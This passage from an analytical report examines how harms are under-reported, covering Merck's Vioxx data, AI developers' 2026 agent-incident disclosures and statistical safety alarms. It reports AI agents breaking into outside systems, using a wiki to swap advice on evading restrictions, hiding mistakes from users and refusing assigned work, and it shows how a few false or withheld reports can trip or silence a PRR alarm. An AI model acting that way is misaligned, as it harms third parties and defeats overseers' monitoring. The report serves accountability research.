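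The internal analysis followed the intention-to-treat principle, which means counting every patient in the group they were randomly assigned to, even if they later stop taking the drug. For protocol 078, the July report covered only deaths during treatment or within 14 days of stopping it. Under this rule, the Vioxx group had six fewer deaths than in the internal analysis, while the placebo group's count was the same.

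Merck lengthened the counting period for protocol 091. The internal analysis counted deaths until two weeks after the one-year study ended, but the July report counted them until three months after. This added one death on Vioxx and five on placebo. Psaty and Kronmal say that Merck did not clearly explain how it arrived at its counts, so the different periods may not fully explain the difference between them. But Merck shortened the period in one trial and lengthened it in the other, and both changes made Vioxx look safer.

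Counting deaths only during treatment can be a good way to detect a harm that disappears soon after patients stop taking the drug. But it misses patients who become ill from the drug, stop taking it and die a month later. An AI developer could make the same mistake by counting injuries only among current users. That count would exclude a user who deletes a chatbot after a harmful conversation and goes to hospital three weeks later.

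In December 2001 the FDA asked Merck whether the monitoring board for protocol 078 knew about the extra deaths in protocol 091, and whether it considered it ethical to continue. Merck replied that protocol 078 had no monitoring board. It had not told the ethics committees at the trial's sites about the deaths because it did not believe there was a safety problem. It described the extra deaths as "small numeric differences" that were most consistent with chance.

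In slides for an internal meeting on 6 November, Merck's own staff combined these trials with a third that the company had stopped early. They calculated that the risk of death on Vioxx was 2.56 times the risk on placebo, and that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about once in 1,000 trials. When they counted only deaths during treatment, the risk was still 2.43 times as high, and the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance was about one in 67.

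Merck did not give the FDA the full intention-to-treat figures until 2003. Protocol 078 continued for about two years after the statistician's analysis, and during that time 20 patients in the Vioxx group and 12 in the placebo group died. Psaty and Kronmal believe a monitoring board would have stopped the trial early. The papers on the two trials, published in 2004 and 2005, described Vioxx as "generally well tolerated". They listed deaths but included no test of whether the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

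Peter Kim, the president of Merck's research laboratories, said that the FDA had received complete data on deaths, according to *Studies suggest drugmaker skewed clinical trial reports* (2008). Psaty and Kronmal agree that the FDA received the data in 2003, so the dispute is about the two years before that. Kim also complained that plaintiffs' lawyers had paid some of Merck's critics. They had paid Kronmal, but Psaty had not worked for either side. The critics' possible bias matters less here because the crucial numbers come from Merck's own documents.

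### Taking events off the list

For VIGOR, Merck had appointed a panel of outside experts, who did not know which drug each patient had taken, to decide whether each reported heart problem was real. Krumholz and colleagues also allege that on 29 December 1999, a week after the monitoring board asked for an analysis of these problems, Merck removed 21 diagnoses, including heart failure, from the list the panel would consider. They say the company dated the change 3 October, before the board's request.

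Mayer had cited the panel as evidence that Merck carefully monitored heart risks. The panel may have judged every case it received fairly, but it could not judge cases that Merck never sent. A halting rule for an AI model would have the same weakness if independent reviewers decided whether each "serious harm" was real but the developer decided which complaints to pass on.

Recoding leaves an event in the records under another name. In Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents, the manufacturer coded some suicidal events as "emotional lability", which most readers would take to mean mood swings. In 2015, Le Noury and colleagues published a reanalysis of the trial's original records, in which they found more suicidal behaviour among patients on paroxetine than the original paper had reported. Readers of that paper could not have corrected the total themselves, because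 the term does not suggest a suicide attempt.

Outside authors do not necessarily stop a company from withholding data on harm. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* discusses ADVANTAGE, another Merck trial, whose published results omitted some patients' deaths. Its first author, Jeffrey Lisse, said Merck had designed and run the trial, written the first draft and sent it to him to edit. When a reporter asked about one disputed death, he said he had relied on the heart data Merck gave him. His name on the paper may have reassured readers, even though it was no evidence that he had checked the company's records.

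### Evidence spread over 30 trials

A company can publish every trial accurately and still leave a harm hard to see. Suppose the developer of the invented chatbot tests a new version in 20 countries, giving it to half the users in each. In every country, the old version contributes to one serious harm and the new version to two. Those are too few to support a conclusion about any one country. Across all 20, though, the new version contributes to 40 harms and the old version to 20, and a gap that large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time.

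Ross and colleagues (2009) did this calculation for Vioxx. They combined 30 trials that had compared it with a placebo and worked out what somebody with all the data could have known at each date. They counted deaths from any cause together with heart attacks and other events caused by blood clots:

| Data available by | Risk on Vioxx compared with placebo | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
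| December 2000 | 2.18 times | 0.93 to 5.81 |
| June 2001 | 1.35 times | 1.00 to 1.96 |
| April 2002 | 1.39 times | 1.07 to 1.80 |
| September 2004 | 1.43 times | 1.16 to 1.76 |

The estimate for December 2000 is high but very uncertain. By June 2001, more than three years before Merck withdrew the drug, the result had narrowly reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. However, repeatedly testing a growing set of data increases the chance of a false alarm. Merck therefore had a harm signal in 2001, though not proof, and could have investigated it with a trial designed to measure heart attacks.

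In MDedge's *Was Rofecoxib CV Risk Evident in 2001?*, Merck said that the analysis "used flawed methods and reached incorrect conclusions". All its authors had worked as consultants for people suing the company. But outsiders could not have done the calculation at the time, because Merck had not published six of the trials, which accounted for 36% of the patients. Those trials came to light only through the lawsuits. Vioxx brought in $2.5 billion a year, or about $8 billion between June 2001 and its withdrawal, so Merck had a great deal to lose if the risk was confirmed early.

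Failing to publish trial data can be just as damaging when the company doesn't intend to deceive anyone. In an early trial of a drug for irregular heartbeats, nine patients died on the drug and one on placebo, but nobody published the results. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* reports that drugs of this type probably caused about 50,000 early deaths a year in the United States in the 1980s. Publication might have led doctors to question these drugs sooner, though one small trial would not necessarily have changed their minds.

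### What Merck believed

Berman concludes from internal emails that Merck knew Vioxx increased the risk of heart attacks while it was promoting the drug. But the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, hired by a committee of Merck's board to investigate, cleared the company after interviewing 115 people and spending more than 53,000 hours on the inquiry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue*. Jay Gould, a securities lawyer not involved in the case, told the paper that he would expect nothing else from a company's own lawyers, who are "not paid to be impartial."

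Mayer cites the verdicts as evidence. By early 2007, Merck had won more than two-thirds of the Vioxx cases that juries had decided. But plaintiffs had to persuade juries that Vioxx caused their particular heart attacks, which is difficult because many people who don't take the drug also have heart attacks. A jury could think that Merck had handled its data badly and still find that Vioxx had not injured the plaintiff.

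Some of Merck's conduct is consistent with an honest belief in the drug. It continued a large placebo-controlled trial in patients with colon polyps, and the results eventually led it to stop selling Vioxx. Its scientists may well have believed the theory about naproxen too, just as staff at an AI company may sincerely blame an injury on something other than their model.

An honest belief less easily explains Merck's report on the Alzheimer's trials. Even if Merck's scientists thought the extra deaths were a coincidence, they could have sent the FDA both counts and let the agency judge the threefold difference for itself in 2001. Merck sent only the less worrying count, which delayed evidence of harm that its own statistician had already found. This comes closer to concealment than anything in the dispute over the three heart attacks.

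### What the 2007 law could change

In 2007 Congress passed a law that requires companies to register most trials of new drugs and submit the results to a public database. Psaty and Kronmal explain that its main purpose was to stop companies from publishing only the trials or results that suited them. Registration shows that a trial exists even if it is never published, so if Merck had registered all 30 of its placebo-controlled trials, outsiders would at least have known that six were missing and could have asked for the results.

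The other methods are harder to prevent. A company could register a trial and submit its results on time, but still choose a comparison that makes its drug look better or code a suicide attempt under a vague heading. Psaty and Kronmal warn that even comparing a trial's original plan with the published paper may not reveal such problems. The public database also would not have contained the internal analysis from April 2001, because companies do not have to publish every analysis they run.

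A legal duty also does not guarantee that companies will comply. A government inspector's report from September 2007 found that the FDA could not identify all the trials it was supposed to oversee, inspected few of them and relied on companies to correct violations voluntarily. A public register helps to identify trials, but somebody still has to notice a missing result and make the company supply it.

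The journal *JAMA*, which published Psaty and Kronmal's study, went further than the law. It already required an academic statistician to analyse every randomised trial it published, and its editors proposed that no company should be solely or mainly responsible for collecting the data, analysing them and writing the paper. Psaty and Kronmal want companies to pay for trials run by independent researchers. They also want every large trial to have a monitoring board, with details of the board in the public register. The register would then show whether a trial had a board, which the FDA had to ask in 2001.

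### Why scandals do not give a rate

The Vioxx case shows that a company can withhold evidence of serious harm for years, but not how often companies do so. Counting the public cases doesn't give the total, because nobody knows what share of cases outsiders discover. Ten public cases would imply a total of about 11 if outsiders discover nine in ten, but 100 if they discover one in ten.

The cases that become public are also unusual. Vioxx had so many users that thousands could sue, and enough money was at stake to justify searching Merck's files. A company that hid a rare side effect of a drug with few users might never be sued. But plaintiffs' lawyers pick out the most damaging documents they can find, so the published record of a scandal may make ordinary disagreements among scientists look sinister.

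Golder and colleagues (2016) reviewed 28 studies that compared published and unpublished reports of medical research, so their findings cover many trials rather than just the notorious ones. Where these studies matched the two kinds of report, a median of 46% of the published documents contained information about harmful effects, compared with 95% of the unpublished ones. A doctor who reads only journals will therefore often miss harms that the researchers recorded.

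This rate measures how often information was missing, not how often it was deliberately concealed. An unpublished report to a regulator can run to hundreds of pages, while a journal article has only a few, so authors may cut a table of side effects to save space. The comparison also misses distortion like that in VIGOR, because a misleading sentence about heart attacks still counts as published information about harm.

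Estimating how often companies conceal harm would require comparing their internal analyses with what they told regulators and doctors for a random sample of trials. Psaty and Kronmal could make that comparison for the Alzheimer's trials only because Merck had to hand over its files in the Vioxx lawsuits.

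## What AI developers have disclosed, delayed and left out

The public learns about dangerous behaviour by AI models mainly when developers announce it or outsiders notice the damage, whereas it learned what Merck had calculated about Vioxx because lawsuits forced the company to hand over its files. In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) studied 18 incidents involving AI agents that were publicly documented between February and September 2026. Most of their evidence came from the developers. They point out that such a collection can include only incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed.

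The table lists the main cases involving OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most involve agents that used or entered other people's computer systems without permission while a company was training or testing them. OpenAI's six reports also cover models that hid mistakes or made up data.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it was disclosed | Who disclosed it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
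| OpenAI: six misalignment reports | From October 2025 | 25 May to 9 August 2026 for at least five | 16 September 2026 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: RubyGems | From 11 May 2026 | By mid-September | 12 May (the attack); 11 September (OpenAI's part) | RubyGems, then outside researchers |
| OpenAI: German wiki | From mid-May 2026, for about two months | Weeks before September, according to Reuters | 4 September | Outside researchers and Reuters |
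| Google: three companies hacked by Gemini | May 2026 | By 18 September | 18 September | Google, after a newspaper's inquiry |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | June 2026 | August | 10 September (to the Australian government) | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | July 2026 | Warnings from late May; the breach on 20 July | 16 July (the attack); 21 July (OpenAI's part) | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic: four break-ins during tests | Before late July 2026 | Late July for three; later for the fourth | 30 July; 9 September | Anthropic |

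These dates reflect two delays, one in detecting an incident and one in disclosing it. OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal in June, but the company did not identify the breach until August, and it then waited until 10 September to tell the Australian government. Better monitoring would have shortened the first delay, while the second depended on how quickly OpenAI chose to disclose the breach. Outsiders can separate the two only if the developer says when it discovered the incident, which OpenAI did not do in its public statement about the German wiki.

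### Two months on a German wiki

DseWiki is a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. It had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). From mid-May 2026, OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits, using the site to exchange advice on how to cheat in their tasks and get around the company's restrictions. SiliconANGLE puts the number of posts at about 17,000.

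Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former trader, found the posts in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agents. The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* stresses that their evidence against OpenAI was circumstantial. About half the accounts had names suggesting a link with OpenAI, but anybody can choose such a name. Much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud service, which many other companies also use.

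*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents stopped abruptly after visitors linked to known OpenAI web addresses came to the site. The researchers inferred that OpenAI's staff had noticed the activity and shut it down. If they were right, OpenAI knew by about mid-July, since the activity had lasted about two months. That was about seven weeks before the public knew and around the time of the Hugging Face attack.

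Reuters published the story on 4 September. La Nación's *Agentes de IA de OpenAI secuestraron un sitio web alemán*, a Spanish version of the report, reported that two people familiar with the matter said OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Four people said some OpenAI researchers wanted a wider investigation but met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers.

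Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* quotes OpenAI's reply: "Claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false." Nolan describes a more serious allegation, that executives pressed employees to keep quiet, and says OpenAI later denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. Both denials are about lawyers and do not address what other managers did. But the accusers are anonymous, and OpenAI had to respond to the first story without seeing the researchers' findings, which the researchers and Reuters had refused to share before publication.

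OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day. It did not immediately answer questions about what it had known or why it had waited for the Reuters story, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki* (2026).

### "Misalignment", not a security incident

OpenAI did explain why it had treated the wiki differently from Hugging Face, in a statement that Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces in full. The company said that when its agents broke into Hugging Face, it followed its usual procedure for security incidents and went public the day after it had made the connection. By contrast, it had treated misalignment "largely as a research question", to be covered in research publications, and it considered the wiki an instance of misalignment "similar to the ones we'd shared".

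This has some merit. OpenAI had already published examples of agents using the internet in unintended ways, and the wiki let anybody edit its pages. Experts also disagreed about how to classify the episode. Outlook Business reported that Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London called it a hacking attempt and that OpenAI disputed this, citing its own analysis. Publicity could also have led other people to a page full of advice on evading controls, although OpenAI's statement does not give this reason.

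But the episode affected people outside the company. The wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, and the agents set up backup pages to keep going. The moderators could not have learned from OpenAI's earlier examples who was filling their site.

Similarity to earlier cases is also a poor reason for withholding a case, because outsiders can't tell how often a kind of misbehaviour happens if the developer publishes only one example of it. Similarity can justify reporting a case more slowly, though. The 15-day deadline for American drug companies likewise covers only reactions missing from the drug's label.

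The Next Web similarly complains that when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it admitted that the model sometimes tries to evade human oversight but was withholding a concrete case of agents doing so. People could have investigated that case, while admitting the general risk committed OpenAI to very little.

Pat Ryan, a Democratic member of Congress, says that he and his colleague Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company refused to answer. If OpenAI already knew about the wiki, this refusal went further than leaving it out of a research paper. Nolan also reports that OpenAI sent the European Commission an incident report about the wiki, but the Commission would not say when it received the report. OpenAI may therefore have told a regulator before it told the public.

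### The attack on RubyGems

A week after the wiki story, the public learned of another case, involving RubyGems, a volunteer-run service for sharing code written in the Ruby programming language. On 11 May automated accounts began flooding it with files, and it had to stop accepting new users for four days, according to Engadget's *OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident*.

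RubyGems noticed the attack immediately, and a member of its security team announced it on 12 May without naming a culprit. Four months later, Von Arx and two colleagues linked the attack to OpenAI, partly because the files resembled those the agents had handled on the wiki. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, finds this resemblance the most convincing part of their evidence.

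OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible and said they had used RubyGems "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information". That may accurately describe the tasks they had been set, but the statement omits the four days when RubyGems had to turn new users away. People in the RubyGems community told the researchers that OpenAI had never informed them of its role, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*.

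Willison sees two possible explanations: either OpenAI still could not find the attack in its own records two months after the Hugging Face incident, or it knew and chose not to contact RubyGems. The first is believable given the volume of data. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, later said that the company's review of past activity covered 50 petabytes, with AI selecting material for people to examine. In that case, OpenAI would have failed to detect the attack rather than concealed it. Under either explanation, anyone deciding in June whether to halt OpenAI's training would have lacked this evidence.

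### Six business days, 12, or longer

On 16 September OpenAI set out a new reporting procedure in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and published six reports with it. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, the company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". It had often waited to combine several cases in one report, or had added them to the documentation for a new model.

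Under the new procedure, any employee can flag a suspected case. Safety and alignment teams review it and place it on one of three tracks, which Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe:

| Track | Time to public disclosure |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Six business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving third parties | Longer |

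OpenAI may publish a first notice before it finishes investigating, but it can delay details for legal or security reasons. Employees who want to disclose a case can appeal to senior leaders if their colleagues overrule them.

The procedure covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems. A case does not have to cause harm or be part of a wider pattern to qualify, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. The wiki would clearly have qualified, so OpenAI could no longer leave out a case like it just because it was not a security incident.

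The deadlines would have been less useful in the wiki, RubyGems, Hugging Face and Medicare cases. These all involved third parties, and OpenAI would probably have put the complicated ones on the longest track. The six- and 12-day limits apply mainly to simpler cases, including many that happen entirely inside OpenAI's own systems, where no outsider is waiting for an explanation. Delaying the public announcement of a break-in is justified because the victim may need time to fix a weakness before attackers hear of it, but OpenAI should tell the victim at once.

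OpenAI's employees also decide which track a case belongs on and whether it needs disclosure. As in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, they could read ambiguous wording in the company's favour. For example, if the countdown to the deadline starts only when they assign a case to a track, time spent arguing over which track to use would not count.

OpenAI would have to publish cases much faster than it did in these six reports. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates for most of the cases. OpenAI discovered the most recent on 9 August and published it 38 days (27 business days) later, more than twice the longer limit. It took 69 days to publish another case, discovered on 9 July, and 114 days to publish several discovered on 25 May.

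### What has happened since 16 September

OpenAI moved much faster after an agent got round its internet restrictions on 20 September, reporting the incident five days later, within the shorter limit. But this was an easy test, because OpenAI's own monitors had caught the incident and it had already stopped the training run. OpenAI was also under intense scrutiny that month, so its response to an embarrassing incident that nobody is asking about will be more informative.

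The Medicare case is less encouraging, though OpenAI had handled most of it before the procedure existed. In June an agent gained access to public and non-public files on an Australian government portal for health statistics. OpenAI found the breach in August during its review of past activity and emailed the government at a public mailbox on 10 September, 10 to 40 days later depending on when in August it found the breach. Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, criticised both the delay and the email, and Lehane conceded that OpenAI "should have been a lot faster", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*.

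Singapore then asked developers to share details of incidents immediately. On 15 October Lehane promised that OpenAI would contact affected organisations there as soon as it was confident that something had happened. He set no deadline, so the longer OpenAI takes to investigate, the longer it can wait to tell them. He said that some governments want a thorough analysis first, while others want to know straight away. That's true, but a company can send a short warning first and the analysis later, as the FDA expects drug companies to do.

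OpenAI also lets affected organisations decide whether it names them publicly. If they decline, it publishes a general account of what it found and did. Victims have sensible reasons to stay anonymous, such as not advertising weak security, but this makes the public record harder to check. A researcher who finds an unexplained attack cannot tell whether one of OpenAI's anonymous accounts already covers it.

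Outsiders have continued to find cases. On 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited wikis, attacked a note-taking tool and burdened its servers with millions of requests. In *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (Januschewsky, 2026), an AI consultant points out that Wikimedia, which bore the extra load, discovered the activity, not OpenAI. He also calls the facts less dramatic than the headlines because the agents did not succeed in hacking anything. Wikimedia's report does not by itself mean that OpenAI broke its new procedure, because the company may not have known about the activity or may have been investigating it.

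There is little evidence on compliance. OpenAI met the shorter deadline at least once, but there is no published list of flagged cases with the dates staff raised them. Without one, outsiders can check how quickly OpenAI published the cases it chose to publish, but not how many it rejected or how long others have waited.

### What other developers volunteered

Anthropic found the three break-ins by searching its own test records and disclosed them in July without an employee first leaking them to a newspaper. This is some of the best evidence that a developer will volunteer damaging information.

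The first search missed a fourth case, which Anthropic found in a later review and disclosed on 9 September. The company also changed its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the test set-up was more to blame than the model. It based this partly on the models' written reasoning, in which they had stated that they were in a simulation. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that by September Anthropic had concluded that this reasoning was biased towards finding that the setting was simulated.

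Anthropic's first account therefore described the basic events correctly but gave a more comfortable reason for them. Its staff may have made an honest mistake, the kind people make when a product they trust misbehaves. The company deserves credit for correcting the explanation, but anyone deciding from the July report alone might have focused on the test set-up and left the model running.

Other companies were slower to disclose incidents. Google took about four months to report Gemini's break-ins. Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also reported incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. A delay of months does not prove that a company hid anything, because it may not have known about the incident at first, as Anthropic did not with its own cases.

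Some of these incidents may share a cause. Engadget reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all blamed escapes from test environments on a setup error by the same contractor, Irregular. One company's disclosure can therefore help others find similar incidents in their own records. If OpenAI had announced what its agents were doing in May, Anthropic might have begun its search two months earlier.

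### Harm to people who use the products

All six of OpenAI's September reports concern unreleased research models or training runs, according to *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026). CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI said the six did not reflect the full range or severity of incidents its procedure covers. The procedure also covers models already in use.

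OpenAI's procedure for misalignment probably leaves out much of the harm that ordinary users suffer. A chatbot can give somebody bad medical advice without taking an unauthorised action, evading oversight or conspiring with another AI system. If the user goes to hospital as a result, the case might weigh heavily under a halting rule that counts serious harms but still fall outside OpenAI's procedure.

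Such cases are also harder for outsiders to find. The agents on the wiki left thousands of public posts, and the attack on RubyGems forced it to close registrations, but a harmful private conversation leaves a record on the developer's servers and perhaps on the user's phone. Users quickly exposed the flattering version of ChatGPT in 2025 because so many of them got the same kind of answer. An error that badly affected a few hundred scattered people might never attract such attention.

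As a result, developers' 2026 disclosures include a fair amount about agents that misbehave in tests, where the victims are mostly organisations with security staff, but much less about injuries to individuals. Yet the halting rules discussed in earlier sections would depend on those injuries.

### What partial monitoring misses

A developer cannot disclose an incident that it has not noticed. OpenAI ran the test that led to the Hugging Face attack without any automated monitor reading the agents' reasoning. It says that its current monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. This estimate deserves some caution because OpenAI is assessing how well its own new system would have handled an old case, but an incident involving hundreds of agents should have produced plenty of signs for a monitor to detect.

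Even a running monitor may check only part of the activity. While OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes left itself instructions to hide mistakes from users. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that a monitor covering 20% of the samples caught this six weeks later.

A monitor that reads only some samples is much more likely to miss rare behaviour than common behaviour. If it reads a random 20% of samples and recognises every case it reads, it has a 20% chance of catching something that happens once. Its chance of catching at least one case rises to about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰) after ten cases and nearly 99% after 20. OpenAI said the model often followed its instructions to hide mistakes, which suggests more than a few cases, so limited coverage alone may not explain the six weeks. The monitor may also have failed to recognise the behaviour, or may not have been running from the start.

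Developers can also monitor the wrong thing. In one experiment at Anthropic, an agent declined part of its assigned work and recorded this in a shared notebook, and later agents that read the notebook also declined. The usual performance figures looked normal, and people didn't notice the refusals for three days. Similarly, a developer that monitors a chatbot for banned words could miss harm from polite, plausible but wrong advice.

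In early September, The Next Web noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had found their agents' break-outs through manual audits and outside researchers, "not once by automated detection". OpenAI's monitors have since caught the incident of 20 September. As detection improves, the number of disclosed incidents can rise even if the agents behave no worse, which will make comparisons over time misleading.

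### Three percentages, but no rate

OpenAI warned that its six reports "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs". The company found, for example, 27 summaries into which one model had inserted unauthorised instructions, but nobody can calculate a rate from that figure without knowing how many summaries the model wrote.

Three other figures from 2026 do have a denominator, and they differ enormously:

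| Source of the figure | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first search of its records | Six runs with break-ins out of 141,006 | 0.004% |
| The UK AI Security Institute's test in July | Ten runs with unsanctioned actions out of 122 | 8% |
| Anthropic's attempt to reproduce its incidents | Runs in which Mythos 5 acted harmfully | About 80% |

The institute's figure is almost 2,000 times the first one, and the reconstruction's is almost 20,000 times the first. All three could be correct. Anthropic's records covered a wide range of tests, and in many of them the model may have had no chance to reach an outside system. The institute deliberately gave the models internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. It warned that these conditions do not reflect how the public uses the models. Anthropic's reconstruction put models into a situation in which one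 model had already misbehaved.

The results also depend on which models were tested. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions in the institute's test, although it took part in only 43 of the 122 runs. In the reconstruction, newer Anthropic models acted harmfully in about 30% of runs. Someone could truthfully quote the 0.004% to make a developer look safe or the 80% to campaign for a halt. Neither figure measures how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, which someone setting a halting rule for a released product would need to know.

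### Comparing two lists of incidents

Developers were the first to disclose most of these cases. OpenAI volunteered its six reports and the Medicare breach, and Anthropic volunteered four break-ins. Outsiders were first to disclose the Hugging Face, RubyGems and wiki cases, and Google made its disclosure after a journalist's question. This count does not settle how open the developers are, because most of OpenAI's six cases happened largely inside its own systems, and only OpenAI could have disclosed them. In cases that affected outside organisations, where a victim or a researcher could also have spoken first, the developers' record is much more mixed.

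Incidents that outsiders find could in principle help to estimate how much is missing. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and seeing what share of a second catch is marked. Here, the first catch would be a developer's private list of incidents, and the second would be the incidents that outsiders find independently. If the developer had listed 30 incidents and outsiders found five, including two already listed, the list would probably contain about 40% of the total, which would suggest about 75 incidents altogether.

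The estimate would be very rough with so few cases, and it would work only if the two searches were independent. Conspicuous incidents are more likely to appear on both lists, which makes it too low. Developers would also have to say which incidents they knew about before outsiders told them. OpenAI apparently already knew about the wiki, but Willison could not say whether it knew about RubyGems.

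## How few false or missing reports change a statistical alarm

Without usage figures, outsiders cannot calculate a rate of harm from the number of reports, and drug regulators often have the same problem. One solution is to compare the share of reports that mention a particular harm, which doesn't require usage figures. If 2% of the reports about one drug mention liver failure, compared with 1% of the reports about all other drugs, that drug may be damaging people's livers. But anyone who can add or withhold a few reports can change the comparison.

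### The proportional reporting ratio

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the share of a product's reports that name a given harm, divided by the same share for all other products. If *a* of a product's *n* reports name the harm, and *c* of the *m* reports about other products do, then

PRR = (*a*/*n*) ÷ (*c*/*m*).

*Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) tested the PRR on the UK's Yellow Card database of suspected drug reactions. The alarm required a PRR of at least 2, at least three reports of the reaction, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from those expected if the drug and the reaction were unrelated. Chance alone produces a value of at least 4 in fewer than 5% of cases.

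This rule produced 481 signals for 1996 to 1998 when applied to the 15 newly marketed drugs with the most reports. On closer examination, 70% were already known reactions and 13% were probably effects of the patients' illnesses. The other 17%, about 82 signals, needed further investigation. So the alarm is a way to choose what to investigate, and most of its signals are not new dangers.

Researchers still use the rule. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents* applies it to Japanese reports on antibiotics and corrects for testing many combinations at once. Without such a correction, checking thousands of drug-reaction pairs will produce some alarms by chance.

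A high PRR also doesn't mean a high risk. Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024) complain in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* that published studies often treat such ratios as measures of how dangerous a drug is, or use them to rank drugs by safety. The ratio describes what people report, which depends on many things besides the drug's effects.

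### Eleven false reports

Suppose a public database holds 1,000 reports about the invented chatbot, 10 of which mention self-harm. It also holds 20,000 reports about all other models, 200 of which mention self-harm. Both shares are 1%, so the PRR is 1.0 and there is no alarm.

Somebody then submits 11 invented reports of self-harm. The chatbot now has 21 such reports out of 1,011, and the PRR rises to 2.08. Chi-squared is 9.7, well above 4, so the alarm goes off. Ten false reports would have left the PRR at 1.98, just below the threshold of 2.

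The number of false reports needed to set off the alarm depends on how many genuine ones are in the database. It would take only three false self-harm reports for a new chatbot with 100 reports, one of them about self-harm. It would take 103 for an established chatbot with 10,000 reports, 100 of them about self-harm. New products are therefore the easiest to attack, and regulators have the most reason to watch them.

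The 11 reports waste some of the reviewers' time if the alarm only prompts an investigation, but they stop the release if a halting rule uses the PRR directly.

### Switching the alarm off

Now suppose the chatbot really does have a problem, and 20 of its 1,000 reports mention self-harm. The PRR is 2.0, chi-squared is 8.2, and the alarm goes off. The developer can silence it by removing reports about self-harm or by adding reports about anything else. A rise in self-harm reports about other models has the same effect:

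| What happens | Self-harm reports about the chatbot | Self-harm reports about other models | PRR | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 of 1,000 | 200 of 20,000 | 2.00 | Yes |
| The developer withholds 10 self-harm reports | 10 of 990 | 200 of 20,000 | 1.01 | No |
| Somebody adds 500 trivial reports about the chatbot | 20 of 1,500 | 200 of 20,000 | 1.33 | No |
| Lawsuits bring in 200 self-harm reports about a rival | 20 of 1,000 | 400 of 20,200 | 1.01 | No |

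This signal lies exactly on the threshold, so withholding a single self-harm report would be enough to hide it, as 19 out of 999 gives a PRR of 1.90. A stronger signal is harder to hide. If 40 of the 1,000 reports mentioned self-harm, the developer would have to withhold 21 of them, or somebody would have to add 1,001 trivial ones.

Filing trivial reports is a clumsy way to hide a signal, but it doesn't require lying. A developer could put a "report a problem" button under every answer and forward each complaint about slow replies or bad jokes to the database. It could describe this as openness, and it would send more reports than any competitor.

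Real signals differ greatly in how many reports would have to be wrong for the signal to disappear. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, searched 20.7 million reports to the FDA for drugs that might cause bone tissue to die. Steroids can do this, so the researchers looked separately at patients with no record of taking them. Among those patients, the signal for mycophenolate, which suppresses the immune system, rested on 43 cases. It would have lost statistical significance if about five of those patients had taken steroids without anyone recording it. The signal for another drug, imiglucerase, would have lost significance only if about 110 of its 117 cases were wrong.

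### When another product hides the signal

In the last row of the table, reports about the rival hide the chatbot's real signal, which is called masking. The chatbot's own reports have not changed, and masking can happen even if its developer does nothing and all 200 reports about the rival are true.

Pariente, Didailler and colleagues (2010), in *A potential competition bias in the detection of safety signals*, measured the effect with French data. They calculated how many of 50 reports about a hypothetical new drug would have to mention bleeding before the PRR gave a signal. The number was nine, but it fell to four after they removed reports about drugs already known to cause bleeding. For strokes, it fell from five to three. It changed little or not at all for the other five conditions they tested, including heart attacks and hepatitis.

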